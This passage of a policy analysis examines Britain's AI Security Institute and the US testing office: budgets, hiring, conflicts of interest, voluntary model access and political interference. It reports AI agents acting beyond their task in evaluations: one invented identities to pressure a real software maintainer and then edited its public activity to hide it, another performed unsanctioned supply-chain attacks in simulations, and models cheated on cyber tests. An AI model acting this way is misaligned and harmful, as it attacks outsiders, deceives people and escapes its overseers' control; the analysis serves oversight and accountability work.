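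A rough calculation shows what better testing would cost. Seventy tasks with five attempts each make 350 attempts. Suppose that every attempt uses its whole budget, at the price of the network test with Opus, which was 85 cents per million tokens:

- At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the full set costs about $740.
- At 50 million, it costs about $14,900.
- At 5 billion, it costs about $1.5 million.

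AISI or CAISI could easily afford the second. The third may be realistic, because AISI expects tasks that take a human a week to need billions of tokens. IFP's plan for an $84 million office sets aside about $6 million a year for compute, and testing four models this way would use all of it. Newer models may also cost more per token than Opus 4.6 did, although the price of a given level of ability keeps falling.

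Staff are a larger cost for testers than compute, and the price of compute isn't yet holding testers back, at least in cyber-security. Somebody has to invent a realistic week-long task, find the set-up that brings out a model's best work, and then, as IFP describes, read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether the model failed or the question was faulty. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 of them if it spent nothing on anything else.

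### Hiring against the companies

Most technical offers at the AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*. The top offer exceeds civil service pay scales by adding a "technical allowance" of £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605. With pension contributions, it is worth about $223,000.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. Divided among 5,300 employees, that is about $595,000 each for six months, or about $1.2 million a year. The real average was probably higher, because the headcount is from September and the company was growing fast. Personnel expenses include benefits, taxes and probably shares as well as salary. Even so, the average employee, including those in sales and accounts, costs Anthropic more than five times what AISI offers its best-paid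 engineers.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has relaxed its pay rules for its most senior post. Its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement, from June 2026, offers £230,000 to £240,000. Its *Director AISI* advertisement, from the same month, offers at most £162,500 for the person who would run the institute alongside that officer.

Slow hiring is as much of a problem as pay. AI researchers expect to go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission enforces the law that civil service jobs go to the winner of a fair and open competition. From 2024 it let AISI skip the competition for certain kinds of specialist if candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews and AISI reported whom it hired. The Commission publishes the more senior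 appointments, which gives outsiders some protection against favouritism.

However, many of these jobs are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing with a 24-month term. Someone in that post has time to learn how AISI tests models but must soon think about a next employer, and the developers are the obvious ones.

AISI still draws technical talent into government despite its lower salaries, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this as one of its main successes. It can offer things a company can't, such as access to unreleased models from several rival developers and freedom from product deadlines. These probably appeal most to people who care about the mission or have already made their money, which is a narrow pool to recruit from.

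### Moving between developers and government

Jade Leung, who led the governance team at OpenAI, became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026 and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The *Misuse Red Team* advertisement says recruits will work with former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. In Washington, CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, moved the other way, joining Anthropic in 2025.

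These moves seem to bring skill, since developers' system cards keep listing vulnerabilities that AISI found. Yet Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to the American office in the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, even though many people in Washington think the office has some of the best technical staff in the government. Hiring former company researchers is evidently not enough by itself, and a bigger team with more money probably finds more. But the cards are an imperfect record of who found what, because the developers write them.

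Nobody has shown that a tester went easy on a former employer, but there are conflicts of interest. A former Anthropic employee who kept shares would own part of a company that investors expected to value at up to $2 trillion, and a bad test result could lower that value. The red team's new recruits may also work on projects with staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is useful because those engineers know how the safeguards work, but it makes the testers colleagues of the people whose work they test.

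Secondments, where an employer lends staff to another organisation, can make the problem worse because the person expects to go back. AISI's advertisement mentions them as one way to join. A secondment from a university or an intelligence agency brings in outside skill at little risk. Someone seconded from a developer, however, would join the team that tests the company's models while having a job waiting there, and AISI would have to keep that person away from those tests.

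An industry background can also lead to a leader's removal. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took charge of the American office. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A ban on hiring from developers would avoid both problems, but would leave AISI and CAISSI with very few candidates who have worked on a frontier model.

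### Public computing power

AISI has priority access to a national programme of public compute worth more than £1.5 billion (about $2 billion), which universities and other researchers also use. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about 19 days, and the New Carlisle data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic cost about 17 times as much. The gap in electricity is wider. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the programme's flagship when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and draws about 5 megawatts, while New Carlisle has a capacity of about 1,100 megawatts.

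Programmes elsewhere are larger, but none has supervision as its main purpose. The National AI Research Resource in the United States began as a pilot in 2024 and gives academics computing time, some of it donated by AI companies. The task force that designed it had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The European Union's AI factories give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers. In 2025 the European Commission also proposed up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. These would be closer in size to a private cluster, but their main purpose would be to help European companies build AI.

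The White House announced the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science, in November 2025 without a defined budget. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for such work. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall. It will pay for grants, datasets and research facilities. The $5 billion is about half of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter.

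More public compute would help AISI study open-weight models and invent new tests. It would help less with testing closed models, because these models usually run on machines owned by the developer or its cloud provider. Even a government with plenty of its own chips could still need OpenAI's permission to examine the company's next model.

Public projects can also come to depend on the companies. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits cost the companies less than their face value. Accepting up to twice its own contribution from two developers gives the government a little more reason to stay on good terms with them, even though testing frontier models isn't the lab's main job.

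### A publicly owned developer

Some people want governments to build frontier models themselves. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by Alex Pascal and Ganesh Sitaraman, makes this case for the United States, arguing that the state shouldn't rely on a few contractors for such an important technology. European campaigners have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that many countries fund together. A public developer would give a safety body staff who have trained a large model and access to a model that no company can withhold, both of which are hard to get otherwise.

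The obvious objection to a public AI developer is its cost. Anthropic is spending on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year, roughly 450 times AISI's budget, and a public developer would have to keep up with that every year. Britain has chosen a much cheaper route, adding £60 million to a fund that invests in private British AI companies.

The public models that exist are far from the frontier. Swiss universities released Apertus, an open-weight model, in 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. A standard estimate multiplies those two numbers together and then by six:

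6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

GPT-6 Astra took about 150 times as much.

A public developer could stay several months behind the leaders, as the Chinese open-weight developers do at a fraction of the leaders' cost. That would train people who understand how these models are made, which alone might justify the cost. But it would not show the government what the newest private models can do, which is what AISI most needs to know. It would also give the government its own product to protect, so if a regulator blocked a private rival's release, people would suspect it of favouring the state's model.

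## Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI tests frontier models before release because the developers allow it. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, AISI had begun testing unreleased models.

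### How AISI gets a model

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists separate arrangements with four companies: voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026 that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It lists none with Meta or xAI, although they may have unannounced agreements.

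These arrangements give AISI far more access than a customer gets. Developers usually protect a model with classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. AISI can have the classifiers switched off to measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. It has also examined an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 before release and tried to defeat the monitoring systems that developers use internally.

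In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) focused on models likely to match or beat the best then available. No British law guarantees it a minimum time with them, so its testing time before launch depends on when the developer hands over the model. Some tests can be done quickly. One successful attack on AISI's hardest simulated company network took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Studies that measure how much a model helps human volunteers in a laboratory presumably take much longer.

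AISI reports the weaknesses it finds to the developer, which can fix them and may describe them in its system card. The developer alone decides whether and when to release the model. AISI also publishes its own reports, but omits the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse.

### The agents that attacked real people

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test soon found that an AI agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then, agents had been acting against real people and organisations for up to three days.

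According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to break into, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These proportions are weak evidence of how often either model would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and accounts behind, and later agents found and used them.

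In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the software's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Much of this was AISI's own doing. It had given the agents open internet access, had the classifiers switched off and never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because an agent also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

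AISI should have anticipated some of this. In April it had published a study in which an agent confined to a test environment worked out which organisation was running it. On 21 July it reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other tests, but for this one it had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". No one monitored the agents live, so they were caught only by a general security alarm.

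Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar incidents of their own, so AISI was no more careless than the companies it tests. But it should be held to a higher standard because it is supposed to know better than they do.

Its candour was more impressive. AISI had published its report by 5 August, eight days after the discovery. That day, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI listed its mistakes and said it would work on an independent review with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It had already alerted GitHub, the site where the agent proposed its code. In October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools, according to the legal news service Out-Law, but this seems unlikely because the report reflects so badly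 on AISI.

Even so, AISI chose how much to disclose, and it was still settling the scope of the METR review with the reviewers when it published. Some of the wording also favours AISI. It says the behaviour surfaced "in a controlled evaluation", although the problem was that AISI had too little control over what the agents did online.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. It tightened the controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-security agency, helped. Most testing resumed around 1 October.

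The changes were meant to contain agents, and they haven't ended ordinary mistakes. Thesis9 reports that a set-up error gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a head start when AISI tested it for a report published by early December. The model broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. The classifiers were off and no defenders were watching, so even without the error, the result would have been a poor guide to what a criminal could do to a real company with the public version. AISI disclosed the error, so readers can discount the result further, but they can't tell by how much.

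### GPT-6 Astra from test to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during AISI's pause. AISI had tested the model beforehand, partly to find out whether it would do what Mythos 5 had done in July.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI did this without risking a repeat. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI gave Astra a cyber-security task and used other language models to simulate everything outside it, including the results of Astra's actions, so nothing Astra did could reach a real person. AISI again had the classifiers switched off, because they block this kind of behaviour and would have hidden what the model was inclined to do.

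GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of AISI's simulations (Constantin, 2026). It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects, although its instructions were only to complete the evaluation. AISI found that it took unsanctioned action more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

The comparison with the earlier models is probably more informative than the 29.2% figure. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it thinks it is being evaluated. Either effect would distort the percentage for any one model, and would also distort the comparison if Astra were better than its predecessors at spotting a simulation.

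OpenAI says that before the launch it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions, added monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised, and restricted access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. But it presents these safeguards as a response to an incident in which its AI took unsanctioned action during a cyber evaluation. The incident involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. AISI's results may have strengthened the case for the safeguards, but OpenAI had enough reason to act without AISI.

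Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and asked readers to weigh it against the failures that remain. OpenAI described the change as a clarification in the card's change log. Customers had no full account of this behaviour from a public body until AISI published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after the launch.

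With its classifiers off, Astra was more vulnerable to these attacks than the models it replaced. OpenAI runs the classifiers, monitoring and access limits that the public depends on for protection.

On the day AISI published its report, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. If a public body had forced this costly decision, it would be evidence that such bodies can counterweigh AI companies. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be much better at tasks done without human help. But the company's internal tests found that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions.

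AISI had no power to scrap Astra 6.1. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision to do so but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

### Weaknesses found and changes made

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is good at finding weaknesses. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 frontier systems and found vulnerabilities in every one. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, its department's annual report for 2025–26 credits AISI's pre-deployment testing with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Neither figure shows how many vulnerabilities the developers fixed.

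There is indirect evidence that developers have fixed weaknesses in their safeguards. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as they had for another released six months earlier. The best safeguards clearly improved, and AISI was telling developers where the weaknesses were. But developers also have their own testers and their own reasons to fix weaknesses, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement is due to AISI.

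The improvement may not be reliable either. AISI found that protection still varied considerably between models. In February 2026 it also published an automated technique for defeating the best-defended systems. The hours of expert effort an attack requires are less of an obstacle when a computer can do the work.

AISI has also documented how fast models are improving. On apprentice-level cyber tasks, the models' success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in late 2025. In biology, AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions on which people with doctorates scored 38%, and the best models now beat that score by up to 60%. Ministers need these measurements to decide what to regulate, but the measurements don't oblige developers to change anything.

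There appears to be no public case of AISI delaying or altering a release against a developer's wishes. It may have done so privately, since a company that gave way would have little reason to disclose it. But AISI has been testing models for almost three years, and if its findings had regularly delayed launches, some sign of that would probably have appeared in a system card or news report by now.

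### Influence inside government

AISI's influence is more obvious on the British government than on the developers. With the NCSC, it has published advice on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers, and studied whether the software industry's system for reporting flaws could work for AI safeguards. When AISI's own security proved inadequate in July, the NCSC helped fix it.

AISI also had direct access to the prime minister. The Star reported in May 2026 that Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Leung became AISI's vice-chair in September. According to Transformer, AISI's interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Transformer counts these links among the reasons AISI seems to have more influence across government than its American counterpart.

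Because Leung held both jobs, someone who understood AISI's work could tell the prime minister about an alarming finding without going through several layers of officials. As an adviser, though, Leung also shared in the government's political aims, which include attracting investment from the companies whose models AISI tests. There is no evidence that this changed a test result, but it would have been awkward for Leung to publish a finding that embarrassed the government.

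AISI avoids presenting itself as a regulator. In September 2026 the prime minister promised to work towards standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, says that AISI will play a key role in this work but "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI wants to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later inform formal standards. Yet it also warns that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that dangers now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their models.

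This position is awkward because the government tabled its clause on inspecting AI companies in the same month. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. The October statement may reflect AISI's lack of legal powers, but it also gives developers, whose models AISI needs to see, less reason to fear that cooperating now will lead to orders later.

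### The argument over voluntary access

Voluntary access let AISI test unreleased models within three months of its launch, when a bill giving it the power to demand access would probably still have been in draft. But this is mainly a reason to have relied on voluntary access in 2023. Britain has since had three years to legislate, and AISI, which already has staff and working tests, could use a legal power much sooner than a new institute could.

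A better argument is that trust gives AISI deeper access. Companies have switched off their classifiers for AISI and let it attack their internal monitoring systems. A developer facing a hostile inspector might hand over only what the law required, and a law written in 2023 would be unlikely to have mentioned internal monitors for AI agents. AISI says developers continue to cooperate because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk".

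Supporters of legislation can reply that a legal power doesn't have to replace cooperation. Parliament could let officials specify the access they need as the technology changes, and AISI could keep asking for voluntary access and use the power only when a developer refuses. Enforcement would be harder, because most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes. Britain could threaten to keep an uncooperative company out of its market, but that would hurt British businesses too.

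AISI's dependence on developers is a serious problem because its usefulness to the government rests largely on seeing models early. If one developer withdrew, AISI would lose early access to perhaps a quarter of the frontier, while the developer would lose some free expert advice. Both sides are aware of this imbalance when they disagree about a finding.

AISI might censor itself, and some of its early record fits that concern. When the business magazine Raconteur profiled AISI, the institute had tested 22 models without naming them and published only two detailed evaluations, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The 2025 Trends Report also pools results, and AISI says it isn't meant to compare particular models or developers. There are innocent reasons for this, such as protecting commercial secrets and keeping dangerous details from attackers. But a customer choosing between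 two companies' models would have learned little from these publications.

AISI's record in 2026 is much better. It published evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by name, and in the title of its September report on Astra it accused an OpenAI product of attacking software projects in simulations. OpenAI doesn't seem to have punished it, since AISI went on to test GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that a voluntary tester can embarrass a developer and keep its access. Outsiders can't tell whether AISI softened or left out any findings. The Astra report also came out after the launch, and a developer might be less forgiving of bad publicity in the week before a release.

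Developers can also withdraw access. AISI went 17 days without early access in the autumn of 2026 after the White House asked American developers to hold their models back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on privileged access, and want it to do more work that doesn't depend on such access, such as supporting British firms that check AI systems. This would make AISI harder to sideline, but it would also move some of its effort away from unreleased models, which few others outside the companies can examine.

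The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises what voluntary cooperation has achieved and wants to protect it, but notes that cooperation doesn't guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Better relations with developers can't fix this. A reserve power to delay a release would matter only in those disagreements, so it needn't disrupt the rest of the relationship much, especially if a separate regulator held it.

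## The US testing office

Like AISI, the US testing office depends on the goodwill of developers, but the damage it suffered in 2026 came from its own government. Between April and November, it lost two directors, much of its freedom to publish and its settled place in the Commerce Department, though it kept testing models throughout.

### From safety to "demonstrable risks"

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, and placed it inside NIST. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Late that year, it worked with AISI to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both institutes published the results. The US institute also hosted the first meeting of the international network, in San Francisco.

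Lutnick's June 2025 reform changed the office's purpose. According to NIST, the office is now the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and must focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. As part of the contest with China, it must also assess foreign models, check them for backdoors and track their adoption.

The word "demonstrable" seems meant to keep the office from working on dangers that nobody has yet observed, but it hasn't excluded much. After agents got out of control in tests at AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, the office helped write guidance on preventing such incidents.

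Some observers thought the reform changed little. MacKenzie called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Others expected the office to switch from making AI safe to speeding up its development, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

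The public reporting of that testing did change. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the office to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, according to NIST. The office then published reports on DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Its renaming as CAISSI that autumn brought no comparable change.

### Agreements with five developers

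On 5 May 2026, the office announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. This gave it arrangements with five developers: the four that AISI lists, plus xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let the office test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as some do for AISI. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where staff can presumably draw on secret knowledge of weapons. By May, the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

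On paper, the office has about as much access as AISI. But the announcement says only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and it mentions no consequence for a developer that ignores a finding.

The threat of stricter rules may have encouraged companies to sign. According to Axios, news reports the day before the announcement said the administration was considering whether to require clearance for new models. The negotiations must have started before those reports, but this explanation would fit Araujo and colleagues' view that companies cooperate partly because they fear stronger enforcement.

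That same month, Transformer reports, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing the three new agreements, without explanation. This made the agreements harder to follow, but the testing continued.

### The director who lasted four days

The office had lost a director by then. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it, and then replaced Burns with Chris Fall.

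Accounts of the switch from Burns to Fall differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Fall while Burns was still being onboarded, and that an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, also describes Burns being hired and fired within days.

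The department's public explanation was that Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, had the "scientific leadership" the office needed. But Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

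A government could reasonably hesitate to put a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models during such a dispute, but the department didn't give that reason, and it presumably knew where Burns had worked when it made the offer. Anyone thinking of leaving a developer to join the office now has to consider whether the administration might fall out with that developer too.

### The halt to published assessments

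On 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the office to pause its public reports on models. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while agencies carried out an executive order Trump had signed on 2 June. It also reflected a growing worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people mount cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons.

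The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Gizmodo reports that some officials thought this gave a new group the job CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

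Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office. His office published the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd argued that open findings help researchers outside government, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws lets American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's new role and asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

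The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) was harsher. It argued that the administration had undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI at all by gutting agencies and being open to outside interests. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

CAISI had partly resumed publishing by November, so the Associated Press's statement that month that the office "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help build cyber-attacks. Its joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 followed six days later, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 followed in September.

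The public doesn't get assessments of American models, and it got very few before June. The latest one on NIST's incomplete list of the office's publications is the December 2024 test of o1. Since then, American models have appeared mainly as comparisons for Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, says that the model's overall abilities are similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Kimi K3 report mentions that the testers disabled the American models' safeguards and that the public versions have them switched on, but it doesn't say how well those safeguards work.

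The security argument justifies some of this difference. Once anyone can download a model, secrecy about what it can do protects little. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a report on an unreleased American model that the model is worth stealing, and criminals could use a report on an unrepaired flaw. Neither risk is a reason for the office to withhold a short summary once a model is on sale and the developer has fixed the flaws. AISI has published findings on several American models without revealing its methods, and American customers who want a government assessment of GPT-6 Astra have to read the British one.

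### A second departure and the move towards the White House

Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April statement had called Fall "the next Director" without mentioning that the appointment was temporary. The department gave no public reason for the resignation, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

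Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also became the office's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it still hadn't by 8 November.

In October, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays the story, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the office about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the office when he told it to stop publishing, and Budd's letter went to the two people with the most direct power to reverse that decision.

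An official said the White House made the move because problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the office's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the administration had recently asked officials at the office to report informally to a part of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the office. It said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and had asked a council of science advisers to report on risks.

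Critics of the arrangement told ABC News that the White House could alter or mute the office's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in the public's interest. Others thought the office might gain more prominence, and perhaps more money, from being closer to the president.

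The second view deserves some weight. Transformer describes the office as peripheral to the decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June, and testers who work beside the people making such decisions are harder to leave out. Jade Leung's two jobs in Britain had a similar advantage. The office would give up independence for a better chance of influencing people with authority. That is not worth it if the reporting line is informal, because outsiders can't find out who received a warning or who decided to ignore it.

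### Strong testers and a thin public record

The office's published work supports its reputation for technical skill. Its joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 came out a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights, which gave defenders a little time to prepare. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack from start to finish in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI noted that the network had no active defenders, and that their estimate of overall cyber ability was less certain than usual because it came from a single set of 41 tasks.

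The office has also kept publishing advice on methods. In October, it contributed to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. They cover agents that break their operator's rules without anyone telling them to. The last two are to notify the government and share information publicly. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do.

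There is much less evidence that the office has changed anything at an American developer. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but its only detailed public reports on American models seem to be the two from 2024. In one more encouraging case, OpenAI said that its work with NIST had uncovered two new vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop, so the office can evidently find problems that matter to a developer.

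The office may be missing from the credits in recent system cards because it finds fewer flaws than AISI. Or it may report its best findings privately, sometimes in classified settings, in which case developers couldn't credit it. The public record would look much the same in both cases.

### Evidence that would reveal private influence

An auditor could measure the office's influence without revealing any of the flaws it found. The office would need to keep a dated log of each problem it reported, the developer's response, and whether a later test confirmed the repair.

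The most useful entries in the log would be the disagreements. Suppose the office reports 100 flaws in a year and developers readily fix 90, but at first think the other ten aren't worth the cost or delay. The office would have a good claim to be a counterweight if developers later fixed eight of those ten before release, but if they fixed none, it would be providing a free testing service, however skilled. A congressional committee or the Commerce Department's inspector general could see the full log in private and publish only the totals.

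A launch delayed after a bad test result would also be evidence of the office's influence, especially if the developer's internal messages showed that managers had wanted to go ahead. Sworn testimony from former employees of the office or the developer would help too. The number of evaluations is weak evidence, because the office could test 40 models and change none of them. Praise from developers isn't much better, since they have good reason to like a tester that helps them and can't overrule them.

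Because no such log is public, it is unsafe to conclude that the office has no influence on developers, but the office also cannot prove its worth when somebody proposes to cut or move it.

### What an executive decision can undo

The Commerce Department set up the office without a statute defining its job, so the administration could change almost everything about it by instruction. Lutnick rewrote its mandate in 2025 without a vote in Congress. No law gave the director a fixed term, required the office to publish its findings or specified whom its senior staff answered to. The administration explained most of its actions in 2026 as ways to get a better-qualified director, protect national security or smooth coordination, and some of these explanations may have been sincere. Together, the actions left the office with no permanent leader, an unclear chain of command and little to say publicly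 about American models.

No report on these changes says that a developer asked for them, and OpenAI had called for a stronger office the week before news of the halt broke. Developers still benefit, because publishing an unfavorable report was the main way the office could pressure them by itself. A developer that disagrees with a private finding now risks less by ignoring it.

AISI has no better legal protection than the American office, since it too exists by ministerial decision. It can still speak publicly because British ministers have so far allowed it. Bills in Congress would establish the American office in law. A president might still be able to replace its director, but if the law required the office to publish, an administration that wanted to silence it would have to ask Congress to change the law or else break it.

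## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which includes the testing office, made Anthropic withdraw a frontier model worldwide by sending the company a letter. The department relied on a law governing what American companies may send abroad.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

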